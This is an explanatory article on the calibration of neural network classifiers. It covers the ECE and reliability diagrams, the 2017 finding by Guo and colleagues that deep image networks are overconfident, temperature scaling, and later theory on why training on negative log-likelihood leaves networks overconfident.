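# Miscalibration in Deep Networks and Temperature Scaling

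## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into animal species, and most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 80%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that image networks of the time gave probabilities well above their actual accuracy. They also reported that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single fitted number, removed most of the excess.

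Calibration matters in practice because people use the reported probability to make decisions. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If its detection network cannot confidently determine whether the road ahead is clear, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. Likewise, a diagnostic system should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards fail if the network reports 99% confidence in cases where it is right 80% of the time.

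### From an image to a confidence

An image reaches a neural network as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The network puts these through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer yields one raw score per class. The raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and have no natural scale, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

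Here z_k is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

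The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". Its confidence is the probability of that class, here 0.84.

Training runs labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the layers, to lower a loss, which measures how bad the outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy. It is the average, over the examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. If the photograph shows a cat, its loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17, and if it shows a dog, its loss is 2.17. The loss on an example reaches zero only when the true class gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

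NLL is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a penalty computed from a forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster announces f, the expected NLL is −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f), which is lowest at f = q. The Brier score is also proper. It sums the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcomes over the classes, where the outcome is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. For a yes-or-no event, its expected value is 2(f − q)² + 2q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = q.

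Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would minimize the expected penalty by announcing 100%.

Training on NLL does not guarantee a calibrated network, because properness concerns the expected loss over all the inputs that could arise, while training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples. A large network can fit those examples almost perfectly, and its performance on them is then a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set. They use a separate calibration set to fit any later correction of the probabilities (many papers call this the validation set, because the same examples can also be used to choose training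 settings). They report results on a test set used for neither purpose. For CIFAR-100, which has small colour images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used 1.3 million, 25,000 and 25,000. They assumed that all three parts came from the same distribution.

### The definition

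A classifier is perfectly calibrated when

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A classifier's confidence is calibrated if, for every p, the classifier is right on a fraction p of the inputs where its confidence is p. The classifier is overconfident if this fraction is on average lower than its confidence, and underconfident if it is on average higher.

The condition applies to collections of predictions, because a single prediction made with 0.8 confidence can be right or wrong without showing that the 0.8 was miscalibrated. It also constrains only the confidence in the predicted class. In the example above, that is the 0.84 for "cat", and the remaining 0.16 could be divided between "dog" and "fox" in any way.

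A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores the image and assigns each class a probability of 0.1 will be right a tenth of the time, which exactly matches its confidence.

Guo and colleagues point out that no practical classifier is perfectly calibrated, and that finite data do not allow a direct check. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, and a single prediction is not enough to estimate a success rate. The solution is to pool predictions with similar confidences.

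### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

The standard picture of calibration, the reliability diagram, comes from such pooling. The analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width (Guo and colleagues used 15 for their main results) and sorts the test predictions into them by confidence. For each bin B_m the analyst then computes two numbers:

acc(B_m) = the fraction of predictions in the bin that are correct

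conf(B_m) = the average confidence of the predictions in the bin

The reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin of predictions. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal mark overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from three images or three thousand. Guo and colleagues therefore print a confidence histogram above the diagram.

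To compare many networks, researchers want one number in place of a picture. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty of them have a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other forty have a confidence of 0.65, and 26 are right, which is an accuracy of exactly 0.65. The gap is 0.15 in the upper bin and zero in the lower, so

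ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

In this example, the ECE equals the difference between average confidence (0.83) and overall accuracy (0.74), but this does not hold in general. If 32 of the forty less confident predictions had been right, the lower bin would have been underconfident by 0.15. Overall accuracy would then have been 0.80, close to the average confidence of 0.83, but the ECE would have risen to 0.15. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

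Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average. In the original example it is 0.15. Both figures are estimates that depend on the choice of bins and the amount of test data.

### Weather forecasters

The idea of checking probabilities against frequencies owes much to meteorology. Weather services had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

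His score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Many later authors count only one of the two classes in a yes-or-no forecast, which halves the score. In his example, a forecaster gives ten probabilities of rain, rain falls three times, and the forecaster scores 0.19. Someone who knew only that rain falls three times in ten, and forecast 30% every time, would score 0.42.

Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts and judged that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He cautioned that even a close match does not establish how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%.

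The definition took its familiar wording in 1982, when the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run. The criterion appealed to Dawid partly because it requires only the forecasts and the weather, not a "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday. He cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated, but noted, as Brier had, that calibration alone did not make a forecast good, since a forecaster who always quoted the long-term frequency of rain would also be well calibrated.

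Dawid's own theorem concerns how a forecaster must assess himself if his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them daily on all that has happened. Suppose someone selects a set of days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. The forecaster must assign probability 1 to his average forecast matching the frequency of rain over a long enough run of such days. Dawid thought this an embarrassment for the theory, because the forecaster must discount any evidence of his own miscalibration, however strong, and cannot coherently correct his own sequential forecasts.

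The difficulty does not affect people who use another person's forecasts. Dawid mentions a common suggestion, which he traces to work from 1958, that users should adjust a poorly calibrated forecaster's numbers, for instance by reading "30%" as 20% if it has rained after 20% of such forecasts. An engineer who corrects the outputs of a trained network is in the same position as these users.

Machine-learning papers usually credit the reliability diagram to *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1982, sometimes dated 1983). Statisticians of that period knew that the Brier score splits into two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration measures how far the forecasts lie from the observed frequencies. Refinement measures how much uncertainty remains within each group of equal forecasts, and it is low when the forecasts separate events that happen from events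 that do not.

If each confidence in the 100 predictions above counts as a forecast that the prediction is correct, the one-class version of the Brier score is 0.2005. This is the sum of a calibration part, 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135, and a refinement part, 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.187. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from the classifier's limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Fixing the calibration while keeping the same two groups would remove less than a tenth of the penalty.

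The ECE is much newer than the diagram. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht on recalibrating classifiers by binning.

### What researchers believed before 2017

The reference point for neural networks was a large comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*. They compared ten kinds of learning algorithm, including neural networks, logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines (SVMs) and several methods built from decision trees. The eight test problems all had two classes. Two came from letter recognition (one was to tell the letter O from the other 25), two from medicine and one from the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Each case was a list of at most a few hundred attributes. Every model was trained on 4,000 cases, and the test sets had about 4,000 to 35,000.

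SVMs and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) pushed predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, which gave their reliability diagrams an S shape. Naive Bayes, which assumes that attributes are independent within each class, pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. The points for neural networks followed the diagonal closely.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana then tried two corrections, one of them Platt scaling, a predecessor of temperature scaling that passes a classifier's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. The corrections greatly improved boosted trees, SVMs and naive Bayes. Neural networks needed little correction. They seemed to benefit slightly on only one of the eight problems, and on average correction made their probabilities slightly worse. When the calibration set was varied from 32 to 8,192 cases, correction helped the networks little with large sets and made their probabilities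 worse with small ones.

They offered a partial explanation. A two-class network typically ends in a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax, and training fits the sigmoid and the layers before it together. The network therefore resembles an SVM that has already been through Platt scaling.

The diagrams make every algorithm look somewhat better calibrated than its typical model was. The experimenters trained networks of many sizes, but for each problem they plotted only the model with the best calibration before or after correction. The error comparison also used models chosen by their performance on the calibration cases, though it scored them on separate test data.

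In January 2005, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) presented an earlier version of this work, under the same title, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society. They tested seven algorithms on seven problems, with 2,000 models per problem, and already ranked neural networks among the best sources of calibrated probabilities. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues, also at Cornell, compared this result with the calibration of far deeper networks on problems with up to a thousand classes.

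## The 2017 finding that newer networks were overconfident

The best-known result of Guo and colleagues comes from comparing two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes, including apples, bicycles and dolphins. Both are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. The first, LeNet, follows a design from 1998 and has 5 layers. The second, a ResNet, follows a design from 2016 and has 110. Skip connections make this depth possible by adding the input of a group of layers to the group's output.

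LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.5%. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was about 10 percentage points for LeNet and 35.5 for the ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above its accuracy. If the ResNet was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%, the sum of its 72.2% accuracy and its ECE.

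The ResNet's probabilities were still better overall, with an NLL of 1.50 on the test images against 1.66 for LeNet. NLL penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination between classes, and the ResNet's better discrimination outweighed its worse calibration.

The comparison also shows that neural networks were not always badly calibrated on problems with many classes. LeNet, an old design, was much closer to the diagonal than the ResNet on the same 100 classes. The contrast with 2005 therefore can't be explained just by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's use of two-class problems.

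### Results on other images and on text

Guo and colleagues measured 19 combinations of dataset and network before any correction. The table gives 15 of them.

| Dataset | Network (layers) | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet (5) | 44.9% | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet (110) | 27.8% | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet with stochastic depth (110) | 24.9% | 12.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet (40) | 26.5% | 10.37% |
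| CIFAR-10 | LeNet (5) | 15.6% | 3.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (110) | 6.2% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet | ResNet (152) | 22.3% | 5.48% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet (161) | 22.6% | 6.28% |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet (50) | 22.5% | 9.19% |
| Cars, 196 models | ResNet (50) | 14.3% | 4.30% |
| SVHN, house numbers | ResNet with stochastic depth (152) | 2.0% | 0.44% |
| 20 News, articles in 20 categories | Averaging network (3) | 20.1% | 8.02% |
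| Reuters, articles on 8 topics | Averaging network (3) | 3.0% | 0.85% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | TreeLSTM | 11.8% | 6.63% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | TreeLSTM | 49.5% | 6.71% |

Most values lie between 4% and 10%. Only the four modern networks on CIFAR-100 exceed 10%, and the ResNet's 16.5% in the well-known comparison is the highest of all 19 values. On CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in ten classes, LeNet and the ResNet differ by only 1.6 points. Guo and colleagues call LeNet well calibrated on CIFAR-100, but its 4.85% there is slightly higher than the ResNet's 4.60% on CIFAR-10. Old and new networks do differ, but the gap in the well-known comparison is unusually large.

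Accuracy and calibration sometimes improved together. On CIFAR-100, training the 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers at each step, lowered both its error and its ECE. DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, also had lower error and ECE than the plain ResNet.

Among the text networks, the averaging networks average a document's word vectors and pass the result through three layers, while the TreeLSTMs process a sentence along its grammatical tree. These networks were also miscalibrated, so the problem is not confined to images, convolution or great depth. Even a three-layer network had an ECE of 8% on 20 News.

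SVHN and Reuters are the two exceptions, with ECEs below 1%. Guo and colleagues point out that the networks made very few errors on both, and that the ratio of ECE to error is comparable to the ratio elsewhere. It was 22% on SVHN and 29% on Reuters, much like the ImageNet networks. A classifier that is right 98% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 2 points on average, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The worst bin on SVHN was still off by 19 points, although Guo and colleagues caution that this figure depends heavily on the choice of bins. The Reuters test set has only 2,189 articles, of which the network misclassified about 65, so there is little data for estimating its calibration.

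### Four controlled comparisons

LeNet and the ResNet differ in depth, width, connections and training. To narrow down which differences affected calibration, Guo and colleagues ran four more experiments, each varying one factor and tracking the ECE.

Guo et al. trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-100, each with 64 filters per layer. Classification error fell as they added layers, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose substantially.

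There is similar evidence within a single network. Early-exit networks have classifiers at several depths, so they can classify easy inputs without running every layer. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports the accuracy and ECE at the eight exits of one such network on CIFAR-100. From the first exit to the last, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and ECE from 6.2% to 13.9%, with one small dip along the way. A larger version of the network was also more overconfident than a smaller one, especially at the later exits.

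Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of width by varying the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Networks with more filters had a higher ECE. Even the smallest networks in the depth and width experiments were somewhat miscalibrated.

**Batch normalization.** Networks train on small batches of images at a time. A batch normalization layer takes the values that a filter produces over the batch, shifts and rescales them to a standard mean and spread, and then applies a scale γ and an offset β that training adjusts along with the weights:

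output = γ × (x − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

Batch normalization keeps the values inside the network in a steady range while the weights change. It speeds up training and helped make very deep networks practical. Guo and colleagues trained a 6-layer convolutional network with and without it. With batch normalization, the network was slightly more accurate but had a higher ECE, whether the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was low or high. They could not pinpoint why. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) still described how to interpret this effect as a question Guo and colleagues had left open.

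**Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which engineers add to the loss to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely:

training loss = NLL + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

A larger λ pulls the weights harder towards zero. Engineers had come to use smaller values, partly because batch normalization seemed to do a similar job. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used values about a tenth of those in earlier years. Guo and colleagues varied λ in a 110-layer ResNet, with batch normalization and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) as the only other safeguards against overfitting. ECE fell as λ rose, and kept falling well after λ had passed the value that gave the best accuracy. ECE rose slightly at the largest values, perhaps because such a strong penalty hinders training.

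Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore gives too little decay for the best calibration. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, repeated the experiment on a ResNet and found a similar conflict. Stronger decay improved both NLL and ECE up to λ = 0.001, ten times the usual setting for a ResNet. Beyond that point, gains in calibration came with lower accuracy, and from 0.003 upwards all the weights collapsed to zero. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* also reports that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated.

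Weight decay may affect confidence both by shrinking the logits and by changing how fast the network learns. In the example with the logits 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, halving all three would lower the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63. In a ResNet, however, only the final layer feeds its weights straight into the logits, because it has no normalization after it. If every weight just before a batch normalization layer doubles, the layer divides the doubling out again, and its output hardly changes. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) explains that weight decay affects such a network indirectly. Without decay, the weights grow large, so each training step changes them by a smaller proportion and learning slows down. The weight-decay experiment varied both effects together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

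### What the experiments leave open

Guo and colleagues report that miscalibration goes together with larger capacity and weaker regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay), but write that they "cannot claim causality". They use stronger wording in their conclusion, where they describe "strong effects on network calibration" but leave the reasons to future work.

Changing one setting of a network and retraining it shows that the change altered that network's ECE, but it does not isolate the cause, because each change brings others with it. Adding layers, for example, also adds weights, raises accuracy and lets the network fit its training images more completely. Guo and colleagues favour this closer fit as the explanation, since a network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its loss further by becoming more confident.

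The experiments are also limited to ResNets and one small convolutional network, and CIFAR-100 has only 450 training images per class. Comparisons across designs are less clear-cut than those within a design. In Joo and Chung's tests on CIFAR-100, a 16-layer network of the older VGG type had an ECE of 16.9%, and a 50-layer ResNet had 14.0%. Both figures are close to those of 2017, which supports the finding that image networks of that generation were badly overconfident on CIFAR-100, but the shallower network had the higher ECE.

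Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest check in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. It covered 39,234 small convolutional designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 networks. The claim that complex networks are poorly calibrated held only "in limited cases". On the shrunken ImageNet, calibration worsened with size, and widening the layers raised ECE from about 3% to 8%. On CIFAR-10, width made only a modest difference, and as networks grew, calibration worsened and then improved. The networks with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 usually did not have the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100.

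Tao and colleagues suspect that the earlier conclusion reflects survivorship bias, because researchers tend to study designs that perform well and ignore the small networks that are both inaccurate and badly calibrated. Their own networks are narrow, with 8 to 64 filters per layer, so the results provide little evidence about very large models. The results do show that the effect of size depends on the dataset, which the earlier four experiments on a few networks could not have revealed.

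Later accounts of the finding left out these qualifications. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, presented it as a general tendency of deeper networks to be more overconfident than shallower ones. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are consistently underconfident on familiar data.

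### How the tools became standard

The 2017 paper's methods have held up better than its generalization about depth. Guo and colleagues used a reliability diagram to show the problem, ECE with 15 bins to measure it, and temperature scaling to correct it. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.3%. They knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration, but in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same single parameter to two-class forecasts to test whether they were calibrated.

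Later researchers adopted ECE, reliability diagrams and temperature scaling. In 2020, Joo and Chung described ECE as widely used and introduced the calibration problem with a ResNet's reliability diagram before and after temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues computed ECE for every network in their benchmark before and after temperature scaling, using nine different numbers of bins, including 15. ECE is also used beyond image classifiers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and finds that longer reasoning lowered ECE on one set of questions and raised it on another.

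Temperature scaling entered general-purpose software more slowly. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, added it to its existing tool for calibrating classifiers in *Version 1.8* (December 2025). Virgil Chan, who wrote the code with Christian Lorentzen, describes the process in *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*. As a rule of thumb, the maintainers accept a method only if it is at least three years old, has 200 citations and has proved widely used and useful. They doubted only its usefulness, because nobody had established what temperature scaling did for models other than neural networks. David Holzmüller and his collaborators resolved that doubt with benchmarks on neural networks and on XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

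scikit-learn now recommends the option particularly for problems with more than two classes, because it fits one number in total where the library's other calibration methods fit separate parameters for each class. The release announcement makes the case with reliability diagrams for a three-class problem.

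## How training pushes confidence above accuracy

Training a network to minimize NLL can leave it miscalibrated, even though NLL is a proper scoring rule and might be expected to produce calibrated probabilities. Engineers normally correct this with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that minimizes NLL on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro call it an apparent paradox that the same loss yields poor probabilities in training and good ones in temperature scaling.

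The usual explanation for overconfidence is overfitting. Training fits millions of weights to examples that the network processes many times, while temperature scaling fits a single number, which can hardly overfit 5,000 images. But this overfitting is unusual, because the overconfident networks of 2017 often classified new images more accurately than older networks did. An explanation has to account for both the overconfidence and the better accuracy.

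### Larger logits after the network has learned its training set

The mechanism is easiest to see with two classes. Let the margin m be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class. The softmax then gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for a correct prediction and m higher, log(1 + e^m), for a wrong one.

Suppose that every prediction has a margin of 2, and that the network is right on all of its training examples but on only 90% of the test cases. Doubling the weights of the final layer doubles every margin to 4. No prediction changes, so test accuracy stays at 90%, but the losses move:

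| Margin | Confidence | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong | Average test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.418 |

All training predictions are correct, so the training NLL falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The test NLL rises from about 0.33 to 0.42 because the loss on the 10% of test cases that the model gets wrong almost doubles.

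Test loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. But every increase in the margin lowers the training loss, so training pushes the margin past 2.2, and this overshoot can't be detected from the training loss.

Guo and colleagues recorded this divergence in a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. NLL then got worse for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their classification error.

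Soudry and colleagues analysed the mathematics behind this tendency in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, the loss of a linear classifier has no minimum and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Bai, Mei and colleagues point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that very large weights make the outputs all close to 0 or 1, so the classifier is overconfident unless the input almost determines the label.

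But the growth is slow. In the example above, the slope of the training loss is −1/(1 + e^m), which is close to −e^(−m) once m is large. If gradient descent acted directly on the margin, the margin would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. So how overconfident a real network becomes depends on when training stops.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified test images. After the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 150, the average test NLL and the test ECE both rose markedly. The misclassified images caused the whole rise in NLL, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The probabilities became more concentrated on one class for both groups, so the network grew more confident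 in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

What Mukhoti and colleagues call the "curse of misclassified samples" need not be a separate cause, because enlarging all the logits produces the same pattern. In the table, the loss on correct cases falls from 0.13 to 0.02 and the loss on wrong cases rises from 2.13 to 4.02, although the scaling treats both groups alike. The size of the final layer's weights is more direct evidence that the logits grow. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the network with others they had trained with focal loss, which restrains confidence. The ordinary network's weights were smaller at first but became larger than the others' between epochs 150 and 250, as miscalibration set in.

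Stopping training earlier does not solve the problem by itself. When Mukhoti and colleagues selected the epoch with the lowest ECE on held-out data, test ECE improved but test error was significantly higher.

### Calibrated on the wrong data

In the margin example, a network gets every training example right with a confidence of 0.88, so it is underconfident on them by 12 points. Raising the margin to 4 narrows the gap to 2 points. Training therefore calibrates the network on the training examples, which it gets right far more often than new ones.

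Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, turned this observation into a general account. They start from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They then make two empirical claims about deep networks trained on NLL. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even while the network makes many mistakes on its training set. The second is that the gap between test and training ECE is no larger than the gap between test and training error. Together, these claims imply that test ECE is at most about as large as the gap between test and training error.

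One experiment used a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that cuts the image into patches and has no convolutional layers. Its task was to tell cars from trucks in a set of 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. Later, the test error kept falling but the test ECE began to rise, and the confidence of most predictions moved to 90% or more. By the end, the training error and training ECE were near zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error because nearly every confidence was close to 100%.

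Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on fresh images at every epoch, so they had no fixed set to memorize. The test ECE then stayed at or below 5% over a wide range of test errors. This is strong evidence that reusing a limited training set matters for calibration, because the task and the loss were the same.

The two claims are less secure. Carrell and colleagues state them informally, say that neither is universally true, and leave their exact scope open. The bound is also loose, because the error gap limits a network's overconfidence without determining it. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a 19-layer VGG network with a test error of 26.4% on CIFAR-100 and an ECE of 19.9%. RepVGG, a later relative, had an error of 22.5% but an ECE of only 5.3%. Both satisfy the bound if their training errors were near zero,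 yet their best temperatures were 2.14 and 1.07. The first network's logits were therefore about twice as large as they should have been, while the second's were almost right.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, help explain why a network should be calibrated on its training data. They show that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its predicted probabilities, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.8, lowers its expected loss. This holds for any loss that only the true probabilities minimize.

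For the proof, suppose the event occurs in 80% of the cases to which f gives a probability of 0.9. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 in those cases lowers the expected loss, because the loss is proper. If the event occurs in 90% of them, no other number gives a lower expected loss than 0.9.

Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues proved a version with amounts. They allow only replacements that change gradually with the probability, and call the greatest reduction in loss that these achieve the post-processing gap. For the squared loss,

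(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The smooth calibration error is similar to the ECE but needs no bins. It is the largest average value of (outcome − forecast) × η(forecast) over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. A similar pair of bounds holds for NLL when the replacements act on the logits. A small gap therefore guarantees good calibration, and a large gap rules it out.

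Deep networks plausibly meet the condition on their training data. A few extra layers can compute a simple correction of the output, so if such a correction would lower the training loss much, training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and describe one version of it as speculative.

Calibration on new data requires the same condition for the test loss. Błasiok and colleagues point out that older image networks fitted small datasets completely, so a low training loss did not imply a low test loss. They expect better calibration on massive datasets, where the two losses are nearly equal. The experiment with fresh images fits this view. However, their theorems do not cover the step from training data to new data, because they assume that training minimizes the expected loss directly.

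### Overconfidence without memorization

Bai and colleagues proved that even a small model with plenty of data can be overconfident, so overconfidence doesn't require a network large enough to memorize its training set. Their proof covers logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the input features through a sigmoid. It assumes favorable conditions, with normally distributed features, labels that come from a logistic model, and many more examples (n) than features (d).

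The fitted model is nonetheless overconfident at every probability p between 0.5 and 1. In the limit where n and d grow together at a fixed small ratio,

p − P(event | forecast p) ≈ C_p × d/n, with C_p > 0

Logistic regression fitted to limited data is overconfident for two reasons. First, the fitted weights are too large relative to their component in the true direction, so when the model forecasts 0.9, the true logit is on average smaller than the fitted one. Second, the weights point partly in a wrong direction, so the true logit varies among inputs that get the same forecast. The sigmoid flattens as it rises above 0.5, so averaging over this variation lowers the actual frequency further.

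Bai and colleagues confirmed the prediction in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Overconfidence appeared at every sample size and grew as the data became scarcer. Logistic regression was also overconfident when they fitted it to 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. It was even more overconfident when they replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from a fitted logistic model. Logistic regression was the right model for those labels, so a wrong choice of model cannot be the reason.

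The theorem shows that overconfidence does not come only from excess capacity. It is consistent with the broader claim that overconfidence comes from fitting a finite sample, since the effect shrinks towards zero as n/d grows. It does not show that the same mechanism produced the ResNet's 16.5% ECE on CIFAR-100. The theorem covers linear models without weight decay or other regularization, and Bai and colleagues expect regularization to reduce the error.

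Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the type of model. When Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a curve that steepens just above 0.5, the fitted model became underconfident, but only for forecasts between about 0.50 and 0.51. They proved that underconfidence cannot occur at every probability in this setting, so overconfidence is still the usual result.

Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Half the cases belong to class 0, with a single feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two classes are equally likely where these ranges overlap, so the true probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at x = 1. Logistic regression cannot match these jumps because it can only produce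 a smooth S-shaped curve.

The S-curve with the lowest expected NLL gives class 1 a probability of about 0.81 at x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. The exact ECE of this curve is about 12%, although a classifier that always predicts 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues use the example to dispute a claim made in the scikit-learn user guide that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimizes NLL.

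The account by Carrell and colleagues does not cover this case. With unlimited data, the gap between training and test error is zero, but the ECE is not. The account relies on the network being flexible enough to be calibrated on its training data, and logistic regression is not that flexible. Overfitting alone cannot explain the miscalibration in this example either.

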